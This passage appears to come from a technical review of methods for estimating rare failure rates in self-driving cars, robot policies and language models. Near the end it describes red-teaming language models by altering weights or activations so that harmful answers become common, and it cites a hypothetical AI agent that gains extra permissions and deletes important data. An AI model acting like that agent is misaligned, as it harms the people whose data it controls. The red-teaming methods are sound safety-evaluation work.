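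The road record is therefore good evidence that these cars have crashed less often than human drivers on the city streets where they operate. It is weaker evidence about the next software release, because Waymo pools its miles across releases to get enough data. The record also comes from cars already carrying the public, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what a developer could show before that. A researcher writing in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that developers already have some confidence in a car before it reaches the road, because they take many precautions. Safe miles then add to that confidence. But the result depends heavily on the initial confidence, which has to be based on evidence other than road driving.

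### A simulated stretch of Interstate 80

O'Kelly and colleagues tried to provide such evidence in 2018 by estimating how often a complete driving policy gets into danger in ordinary traffic. They built a simulation of about 2 kilometres of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California, from surveyors' records and satellite images. The car under test shared the road with five others. At the start of each run, the simulator drew every car's position, angle and speed at random, with speeds between 10 and 20 metres per second.

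The other drivers were neural networks trained on video of real traffic from the same stretch. During training, one network learns to imitate drivers while a second learns to distinguish its actions from the recorded ones. The imitator is rewarded when the second network mistakes its actions for recorded ones. O'Kelly and colleagues trained several imitators and fitted a normal distribution to the 404 weights in the final layer. They drew a new set of weights from this distribution for each run, which produced a new style of driving.

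A run counted as a failure if the time to collision fell below a threshold, such as 0.14 seconds. The cross-entropy method learned which starting positions and driving styles made failures more common. O'Kelly and colleagues tested one policy that relies on lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances, and another that also uses camera images. The table gives estimated failures per million runs, with standard errors. Both methods used 100,000 runs per estimate for the lidar policy and 50,000 for the camera policy.

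| Policy | Threshold | Plain Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 0.14 s | 20 ± 14 | 20 ± 9 |
| Lidar | 0.19 s | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| Camera | 0.22 s | 113 ± 46 | 59 ± 18 |
| Camera | 0.24 s | 432 ± 90 | 190 ± 31 |

The cross-entropy method reportedly produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain Monte Carlo, but this speed-up doesn't count the runs used for learning. For the lidar policy, learning took 500,000 runs. Plain Monte Carlo with all 600,000 runs would have had about half the cross-entropy method's standard error at the 0.14-second threshold. For the camera policy, learning took only 20,000 runs, so the method still does better than plain Monte Carlo at 0.22 seconds. The reduction in runs also mattered more for this policy because its images made each run about 15 times slower to simulate.

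O'Kelly and colleagues describe the camera estimates as better calibrated than those from plain Monte Carlo, but all four reported camera estimates are lower than the plain ones. At 0.24 seconds, the gap is about 2.5 times its standard error. The lidar estimate at 0.19 seconds is also about 2.5 standard errors below the result of a much longer plain Monte Carlo test of 1.3 million runs. Chance might explain these gaps, since they are among the largest of eight comparisons. But a proposal distribution that misses some of the failures would also lower the estimates, and this one had a single peak for each quantity.

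In the dangerous runs, the other cars started in positions that boxed in the car under test, and those behind it drove about 20% faster than usual. They also changed lanes and braked hard more often. Many of the worst runs ended in sideswipes, partly because of how O'Kelly and colleagues measured danger. They calculated the time to collision from the centre of the car and stopped measuring at impact. A car is longer than it is wide, so a vehicle that hits its side gets closer to the centre than one that hits its bumper, and the crash ranks as more dangerous.

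A year later, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, applied the approach to OpenPilot, a commercial driving system from Comma AI. They describe their work as the first independent evaluation of a complete commercial system. The study shows that outsiders can run such a test without access to the software's inner workings.

### Traffic that misbehaves only at critical moments

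Real traffic involves many more vehicles and longer trips than the Interstate 80 test, and importance-sampling weights become erratic when a test changes many disturbances at once. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, avoided this by changing very few disturbances. The surrounding cars drive normally except at selected moments, when a selected car is more likely than a real driver to make a dangerous move. Every other decision keeps its natural probability, so it contributes a factor of one to the weight.

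This works because most accidents involve only a few vehicles. Feng and colleagues cite federal data showing that 91.5% of people killed in US motor vehicle crashes in 2018 died in crashes involving one or two vehicles. The difficulty is choosing when to make a dangerous move, so a learned model estimates how much danger each possible move would create. The model uses a stand-in for the car under test because testers usually don't know how the real one will react.

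The natural probabilities came from recordings made by instrumented cars around Ann Arbor, Michigan. At each step, the simulator picks one of 33 moves for a driver: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 accelerations between −4 and 2 metres per second squared. It picks each move as often as drivers made it in recordings of similar situations. Feng and colleagues simulated about 20,000 kilometres of driving and found that speeds and gaps between cars closely matched the recordings. But human drivers would average only about 0.02 crashes over that distance, so this comparison gives little information about the rare moves that cause crashes.

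### Training on the steps that matter

Reinforcement learning could in principle teach the surrounding cars when to misbehave, but crashes are so rare that the useful signal disappears in noise. When no crash is near, it makes practically no difference whether a car speeds up slightly. Such steps add nothing to the lesson on average, yet each one adds random error. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, remove them from the training data:

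1. Simulate a drive and estimate at every step how likely a crash is within a short time, such as one second.
2. Discard the steps where a crash is practically impossible, and the whole drive if no other steps remain.
3. Join the remaining steps together, so that the reward at the end passes directly from one critical step to the one before.
4. Train the network on this shortened drive.

In one crash, a car cut in and made the tested car brake, and 2.8 seconds later another car changed lanes into it. The training procedure discards the 28 harmless steps in between, so the network can connect the first move with the crash. In a trial aimed only at causing crashes, the procedure discarded 99.3% of steps and 80.5% of drives. The network learned to cause more crashes, while ordinary reinforcement learning, trained on every step, made no progress.

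For estimating a crash rate, causing as many crashes as possible is the wrong goal. The reward is instead

reward = −1{crash} × [p(x) / q(x)] × [p(x) / b(x)]

Here p(x) is the probability of the whole drive in natural traffic, q(x) is its probability under the proposal being trained, and b(x) is its probability under a fixed distribution that supplies the training drives. Averaging over drives from b(x) cancels b(x) and leaves

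average reward = −∫ (p(x)² / q(x)) 1{crash} dx

This is the negative of the integral in the variance of importance sampling, so the highest reward gives the most precise estimate. Drawing the training drives from a fixed distribution matters because a proposal trained on its own drives would rarely produce the crashes it had made too unlikely, and so would not learn to correct the mistake. When Feng and colleagues trained a proposal on its own drives, the crash rate rose substantially during training, but the final estimate was too low.

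### A real car among virtual ones

Feng and colleagues tested the method on simulated highways and a simulated copy of a busy German roundabout. They then tested it with a real Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on a highway track and an urban track in Michigan. The car drove on an empty track while a traffic simulator moved virtual vehicles around it, so a collision with one would cause no damage. Software synchronized the car with the simulator and added the virtual vehicles to what the car perceived, so it braked and steered as if they were there.

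The table shows how many tests were needed for a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus 30%.

| Setting | Natural traffic (calculated) | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated two-lane highway, 4 km | 29 million | 13,000 | 2,200 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
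| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

The evidence is strongest for the simulated 400-metre drives, where Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million tests in natural traffic. These tests produced about 37 crashes, and the weighted estimate from trained traffic agreed with that crash rate. With so few crashes, the natural-traffic rate has a relative error of about 16%, so the comparison could not detect smaller disagreements. The same trained traffic also gave an accurate estimate for a second simulated car, and did so about a thousand times faster than testing in natural traffic.

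Nobody can check the track results this way, because it would take more than 20 million drives with a real car. The precision is also surprisingly high. In the earlier notation for importance sampling, where the squared relative error is D/N, achieving that precision with 156 tests implies a mismatch D of about 5 between the proposal and the true failures. The simulated 400-metre drives imply a D of about 3,000, and even the hand-placed proposal in the two-aircraft example had a D of 18. The proposal may really have suited the Lincoln that well, or it may have missed some of the failures. The track tests are therefore stronger evidence that the set-up works with a real car than they are of the car's crash rate.

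### Drivers and crashes missing from the models

The two programmes rest on almost opposite assumptions about other drivers. In O'Kelly and colleagues' simulation, all five other cars share one draw of the 404 weights for a whole run, so the traffic as a whole can be aggressive or timid, but one reckless driver can't appear among four careful ones. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, each decision depends only on the current positions and speeds, so a driver can make a bad move at any moment but can't be persistently reckless or distracted.

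Treating each moment as independent probably makes some crashes seem rarer than they are. Suppose a driver behind the car under test looks away 1% of the time, and a crash requires three seconds of inattention. If each second were independent, the probability of three inattentive seconds in a row would be one in a million. If the driver's lapses last six seconds each, the probability is about one in 200.

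| | O'Kelly and colleagues (2018) | Feng and colleagues (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of driver behaviour | Video of Interstate 80 | Instrumented cars in Michigan |
| Speeds | 10–20 m/s at the start | 20–40 m/s in the recordings |
| What varies | Starting positions and one shared driving style | Each car's move at every step |
| Weather and light | Not varied | Dry roads in daylight |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | None | None |

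Feng and colleagues' work also excludes crashes caused by harder braking, because no surrounding car slows by more than 4 metres per second squared. The lead car that exposed the flawed motorway policy in Kuutti and colleagues' tests could brake at up to 6. A policy that follows too closely to survive a real emergency stop could therefore look safe in Feng and colleagues' tests. Their 2023 study added roundabouts and city streets, but they say it mainly varied the road layout and the vehicles. They suggest adding conditions such as weather once enough recordings exist.

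Waymo's crash data give an idea of how much these gaps matter. Pedestrians and cyclists were involved in 16 of its 183 injury crashes, and human drivers would have had 158 such crashes out of 1,024. A simulation with only vehicles would therefore leave out about 9% of Waymo's injury crashes and 15% of the human ones. In another 88 of Waymo's injury crashes, the front of one vehicle hit the rear of another. *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the insurance institute's findings, reports that driverless vehicles were unlikely to be the striking vehicle in such crashes. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes may therefore depend largely on how attentive the driver behind is, which memoryless traffic models represent poorly.

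### Simulation in developers' safety arguments

Before releasing new software, Waymo assesses it using a safety case, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. According to Waymo's public safety page, the argument covers the system, the tests, and their results, and the company compares each candidate release with acceptance criteria. The page gives neither those criteria nor a simulated crash rate, so outsiders can't judge how much the release decision depends on simulated crashes. They can check the crash record on the road, which Waymo treats as confirmation after release.

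Waymo does publish one simulated result, for which its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put the Waymo system in the place of one of the drivers. The system avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The result is useful evidence about the situations in which people die. But it doesn't give the software's own failure rate, because the crashes come from the failure distribution of human drivers, which leaves out situations that people handle easily and the software doesn't.

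Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) also states that the company's safety data validate ten principles behind its AI, the first being that cars need other sensors besides cameras. Waymo's crash record supports the claim that the whole system works well, but it can't show what the same car would have done with cameras alone, because every mile came from cars with the full set of sensors. A developer could test whether the other sensors are needed by simulating both versions under the same disturbances.

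US regulators mostly receive information about crashes that have already happened. Companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, but according to IIHS they don't have to report how far their cars have driven, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. For every other company, outsiders can't calculate the crash rate on the road, so they can't compare it with a simulated one. IIHS wants a national system that records both crashes and miles. Aviation has gone further in at least one case, the certification work with the runway detector described earlier.

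Feng told Tsinghua University that manufacturers, governments and insurers would need this type of research to decide whether self-driving cars are ready for large-scale use. Researchers have continued to develop the method. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses dense reinforcement learning to adapt the test traffic, and *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites the method as evidence that learned testers can expose failures. The commercial truck study described earlier applied failure search to a developer's real software. Before a regulator could rely on a simulated crash rate, the developer would have to publish the traffic model used to calculate it and show that the same model correctly predicted the crashes of an earlier release.

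## Do the methods work for general-purpose robots and language models?

A general-purpose robot takes an instruction in words and passes it, along with its camera images, to one large network that controls its arms. The possible disturbances include the lighting, the position of each object, other items on the table and the wording of the request. Engineers can fit a traffic model to recordings of real drivers, but nobody has a comparable model of how these conditions vary in kitchens. Trials on a real robot are also slow, so a study may have only a few dozen for each condition.

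It helps to split the failure rate by condition, c:

p = Σ P(c) f(c)

P(c) is how often the robot meets a condition, such as blue light, and f(c) is how often it fails under that condition. Some recent methods estimate f(c), and others only rank the conditions from worst to best. Neither result gives an overall failure rate without P(c).

### Predicting failures from edited photographs

Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, tried to find out which conditions would make a robot arm fail without first running the arm in them. They studied two policies that had learned to grasp objects from over 3,000 demonstrations. The method has four steps:

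1. Take photographs from the start of ordinary runs and have an image generator edit them, for instance to add a person or turn the light blue. A second model discards edits that don't match the instruction.
2. Feed the edited images to the policy and record the network's internal representation of each.
3. Measure how far each representation is from the nearest ones for ordinary images, and flag it if the distance exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set so that the share of ordinary images flagged equals the policy's ordinary failure rate, about 35%.
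4. Use the share of edited images flagged as the predicted failure rate in the new condition.

An image unfamiliar to the network may not lead to a failure, so the researchers checked the predictions on the real arm. They ran each policy at least 20 times in each of 12 conditions, for over 500 trials in all. The predicted and real orderings of the conditions had a rank correlation of 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other. Predicted success rates were off by 10 percentage points on average for the first policy and 19 for the second.

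Majumdar and colleagues describe these errors as roughly what 20 trials would produce by chance. That is fair for the first policy. If the true success rate is 50%, 20 trials give an average error of 9 points, even when the prediction is perfect. The second policy's error is about twice that, so some of it must come from the method.

The ranking is useful because people are bad at guessing which changes will hurt a policy most. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to 10%, while a person standing close to the table made little difference. The researchers then collected about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the policy was predicted to do worst, and retrained it. Its success rate rose by a factor of two to seven in those conditions, and by a factor of two to five under other lights and backgrounds for which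 they had collected no new demonstrations.

The method can't find failures whose cause isn't visible in an image, such as an object that is heavier than it looks. It also uses only the first image of each run, so it may miss problems that develop later. It gives f(c) but not P(c), and the overall failure rate depends on both. A wrong table height adds about half a percentage point to that rate if it affects one table in a hundred, but 27 points if it affects half of them.

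*RoboMD* (2024) also looks for conditions that cause failure, but it uses a reinforcement learner that picks conditions one after another, much like the tester in adaptive stress testing. The learner searches a space in which images and descriptions with similar meanings lie close together, so it can also rank conditions it never tried. Engineers can use the ranking to choose data for retraining, but it doesn't give them a failure rate.

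### A failure rate from 50 trials

Testers can still estimate the true failure rate with a risk ranking if they use it only to choose the tests and record how likely each choice was. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, from July 2026, applies this method to a real robot arm that has to put a banana on a plate. The arm runs π0.5, a general-purpose policy from the company Physical Intelligence, and the disturbance is the placement of the objects.

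The researchers trained a small network on 99 labelled runs to score the risk of 10,000 possible placements. They say the score only ranks placements and is not a calibrated probability. They then tested 50 placements drawn from a proposal distribution that favours high scores but includes a uniform component, and weighted the failures as in ordinary importance sampling.

| Policy | Estimated failure rate | 95% interval |
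|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.2% | 6.2–16.7% |
| Retrained on randomly chosen placements | 18.1% | 9.4–28.3% |
| Retrained on placements chosen by risk | 6.1% | 1.8–11.9% |
| Risk-trained policy for high-risk placements, original for the rest | 3.7% | 1.3–6.6% |

The intervals for the original policy and the final combination are about as narrow as 140 to 190 plain trials would give, so the weighting reduced the number of trials needed. But the intervals come from resampling the same 50 trials, so they can't account for failures that didn't occur in those trials. The effective sample size, calculated here over all 50 trials, is only about 12, which means a few placements with low risk scores have much of the weight. One more failure among them could change the estimate considerably.

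Another weakness is that the same network's risk scores determined the placements for retraining and for the test, and also determine which policy controls the arm. If the network wrongly scores a kind of failure as safe, the retraining, the test and the choice of policy could all miss it.

These figures are true failure rates, but only for a distribution that gives equal weight to 10,000 placements on one table. The same limit applies to the paper's tests on the Go2, the four-legged robot mentioned earlier. Its estimated failure rate, from about 120,000 weighted simulations, was 3.6 in 10,000 before retraining and 1.5 in 10,000 after. The simulator drew bumps and hollows evenly from a grid of 10,000 shapes, and real ground may not match that distribution. In matched runs, which the testers had deliberately made difficult, retraining fixed 681 failures but caused 335 new ones.

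Neither the arm nor the Go2 was tested with different wordings of an instruction. A tester could easily add them to the list of disturbances, but would have to estimate how often users choose each wording. Recorded requests from an earlier version of the robot would be a better source for this estimate than guesses.

Predicting a failure while the robot is working is a separate task. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) develops monitors for this. One checks for inconsistencies between the successive actions a policy plans, and another uses a vision-language model to check whether the task is progressing. Such a monitor can stop a run that is going wrong, but it doesn't estimate how often runs go wrong. If the monitor can stop the robot, it is part of the system under test, so engineers have to measure the failure rate with it switched on.

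### Two sources of chance in a language model

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, its network calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the program usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Chance therefore enters through the draws as well as through the user's request.

For the second source, the disturbance model is known exactly. Anyone who can run the language model can calculate the probability of a whole answer by multiplying the probabilities that the network gave to each of its tokens. There is no such exact formula for gusts of wind or the movements of pedestrians. The requests are as hard to model as kitchens, although a developer who has records of past use can start from those.

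Deployed language models process billions of requests a day, while safety tests typically contain hundreds or thousands, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Very small failure probabilities therefore matter, because a failure that occurs once in a billion requests would happen every day and almost never appear in a test.

### Rare words from random text

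*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied a small version of the problem in which only the input is random. Wu and Hilton drew strings of tokens from eight simple distributions, such as English words in random order or fragments of computer code, and always took the model's most probable next token. They counted it as a failure if the model produced one particular token. Their three models had between one and four layers, which was very small for 2024.

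Each method could run a model 65,536 times, and the target tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, so plain Monte Carlo would usually have found nothing. To get reference values, Wu and Hilton ran 4.3 billion random inputs. A token with a probability of one in a billion would appear about four times in that many runs, giving a relative error of about 50%, which is good enough to check the order of magnitude.

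Two of their methods use importance sampling. The one that worked better on the larger models draws inputs from

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(M(x) / T)

where M(x) is the score that the model gives to the target token after input x, and T controls how strongly the proposal favours high scores. The score does the job of a safety margin, because it rises before the token actually becomes the most probable one. A Markov chain explores this distribution by replacing one token of the input at a time.

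A third method estimates how often a network produces a target token without searching for an input that triggers it. It records the network's internal activations on ordinary inputs and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the token. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent, which uncorrelated parts may not be.

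Importance sampling gave better estimates than this recombination, and both did better than plain Monte Carlo. But Wu and Hilton point out that importance sampling depends on finding failures. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which is a scrambled code made from the input. It is infeasible to find an input that produces a given code, but the probability of getting that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

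Many of the estimates were exactly zero, which the scoring rule couldn't handle, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's output with a curve fitted to the known probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* objects that nobody would have those probabilities in practice, and proposes a score that accepts zeros. It also applies multilevel splitting to the internal activations instead of the text. When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting beat the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer one. When the score penalized underestimates much more, recombination could do better, because its errors tend to be overestimates. Splitting is also biased, because it samples from a distribution fitted to the activations rather than the real one.

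### Extrapolating from the worst requests

Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, let both the request and the answer vary. For each request in a test, they estimated the probability that the model's answer would show a particular unwanted behaviour. This is more informative than recording whether a single answer passes or fails, because two requests that have never led to a failure can still have very different probabilities, such as one in a million and one in a thousand. The few requests with the highest probabilities often account for most of the risk.

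The method predicts how that highest probability grows with the number of requests, n. It assumes a power law:

−log Q(n) = C n^(−k)

Only one request in n has a probability above Q(n), and C and k are constants fitted to the ten highest values in the test. Suppose one request in 100 has a probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and under the power law it shrinks by a third of its current size each time n grows another tenfold.

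| Requests | Expected highest probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The forecast is sensitive to the few values it is fitted to. If the second value had been one in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 requests would have been about one in 3,000, which is 50 times lower. Fitting ten values instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

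Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance, and the researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and they were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the requests was too low 72% of the time.

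The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If 72% of them were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by at least a factor of 3,000 on average. Many of these probabilities were so small that even an error of that size made little practical difference.

The same forecasts also give the probability that at least one answer in a whole deployment fails, which is the closest they come to a failure rate. This probability can be high even when no single request is dangerous. If each of 100,000 requests has one chance in 100,000 of a bad answer, the probability of at least one bad answer is 63%. When made from 1,000 requests, forecasts of the deployment-wide probability were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

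In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without generating any text, but real answers can express the same content in many ways. In a smaller test, they sampled whole answers and looked for a keyword. The method then correctly predicted 75% of the time whether more than half of the answers to the most dangerous request would be failures.

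All the forecasts assume that future requests come from the same distribution as the test, so they don't account for people who keep changing a request until it works. The largest deployment in the study was only about a thousand times the size of the test, so the power law has not been checked at billions of requests.

### Altering the model to make failures common

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a language model fails on one fixed request, where the only randomness is in the model's answer. Importance sampling requires a proposal distribution that produces failing answers often but otherwise stays close to the original model. The paper uses the same language model with its weights slightly altered by training. The probability of any answer can be calculated under both versions, so the answer's importance weight is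 easy to compute as a product of probability ratios, with one per token instead of one per time step.

How many answers the test needs depends on two things. Let r be the share of answers that fail under the altered model. The squared relative error after N answers is D/N, as before, and Yang and colleagues split D into two parts:

D = (1 − r)/r + χ²/r

The first part is large if failures are still scarce. In the second, χ² measures how much the mix of failures differs from the mix the original model would produce. In the two-aircraft example, where the good proposal has D = 18.2 and r is a quarter, scarcity accounts for 3 and the mismatch for the other 15.2. Making every run fail would therefore help little if the failures were of the wrong kinds.

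Training has to deal with both parts. In each of 300 steps, the altered model writes 128 answers, and the training adjusts its weights to raise

S − λR

The guide S rises as the model gets closer to failing. R measures how far the altered model's next-token probabilities move from the original's, summed over the answer. The penalty λ increases when the importance weights become too uneven and decreases when they are very even, so it needs no manual tuning.

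The tests covered 319 events on two models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million weights) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). For most events, the test was whether a certain word appeared in a short text. The table shows how many GPT-2 answers it took to get an estimate within a factor of ten of the truth in 95% of repeated tests. The last column includes training time.

| Event | Probability | Plain Monte Carlo | Altered model | Total computing time |
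|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare word within 50 tokens (average of ten words) | 10 to 100 in a billion | 92 million | 1,100 | 950 times less |
| "the", "was", "connect" in that order within 10 tokens | 1.3 in a million | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times less |
| The same three words in any order | 3.7 in a million | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times less |
| "the", "was", "and" in any order within 10 tokens | 0.66% | 455 | 256 | 146 times more |

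A factor of ten is a loose standard, since an estimate of one in 100 million means the true rate could be anywhere from one in ten million to one in a billion. That may still be enough to tell whether a failure will happen every day or once in a decade. Plain Monte Carlo meets this standard after about 3/p answers, where p is the failure probability, compared with about 100/p for a relative error of 10%. Yang and colleagues report that the savings shrink as the required accuracy increases.

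Gemma-2 needed about 1,400 answers for single words in texts of ten tokens, and GPT-2 needed about 350. Larger models may well be harder, and most people use models far larger than either of these.

### Failures that the altered model leaves out

The main danger is under-coverage, where the altered model produces some kinds of failure too rarely. Small differences in token probability compound over a long answer. If each of 50 tokens is 10% less likely under the altered model than under the original, the whole answer gets a weight of about 190, and most tests will miss it. The one-centred proposal in the two-aircraft example missed half of the failures in this way, and a language model can fail in far more than two ways.

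The three-word events in the table illustrate this. Three words can appear in six orders, and the altered model has to keep all six in roughly the right proportions. The event that allows any order is about three times as common as the one that requires a fixed order, yet it needed nearly four times as many answers.

Average squared error, a common measure of accuracy, can hide the problem. In one preliminary test on a word with a probability of about one in ten billion, the estimates were widely scattered and mostly too low, yet by this measure the test showed the method's greatest improvement over plain Monte Carlo. An estimate that is too low can be wrong by at most 100% of the true value, while one that is ten times the true value is wrong by 900%, so repeatedly missing failures adds little to the squared error. Yang and colleagues therefore measure error in factors of ten, so that an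 estimate ten times too low counts as much as one ten times too high. They also warn that a sample with even weights may still miss some kinds of failure.

The quality of the guide, S, matters just as much. For a single word, S is the average log-probability of that word at each step, so it measures the event almost directly. Real failures rarely have a guide this obvious. Yang and colleagues discuss an AI agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes important data. Rewarding any delete command would waste runs on many harmless attempts, but rewarding one particular command would miss other ways of deleting the data, and the penalty on R can't recover them.

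Yang and colleagues chose the word events because their probabilities can be estimated precisely even if the word never appears in the sampled answers. For each ordinary answer, one adds up the probabilities that the network gave to the word at every step up to its first appearance. The expected value of this sum is exactly the probability of the event, so the average over many answers is an estimate of it. For the rarest words, the reference values had a relative error of about 1%. This calculation is not available for most harmful answers.

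*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) comes closer to a real safety problem by estimating the probability of harmful answers. The method makes a model less safe by shifting its internal activations in a harmful direction. In one variant, this unsafe version writes only the first few tokens and the original model finishes the answer, so only those first tokens affect the importance weight. Yang and colleagues report that the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain Monte Carlo for probabilities around one in 10,000. However, it needs examples of harmful answers to start from, and the lowest nonzero probability they could check against plain Monte Carlo was also one in 10,000.
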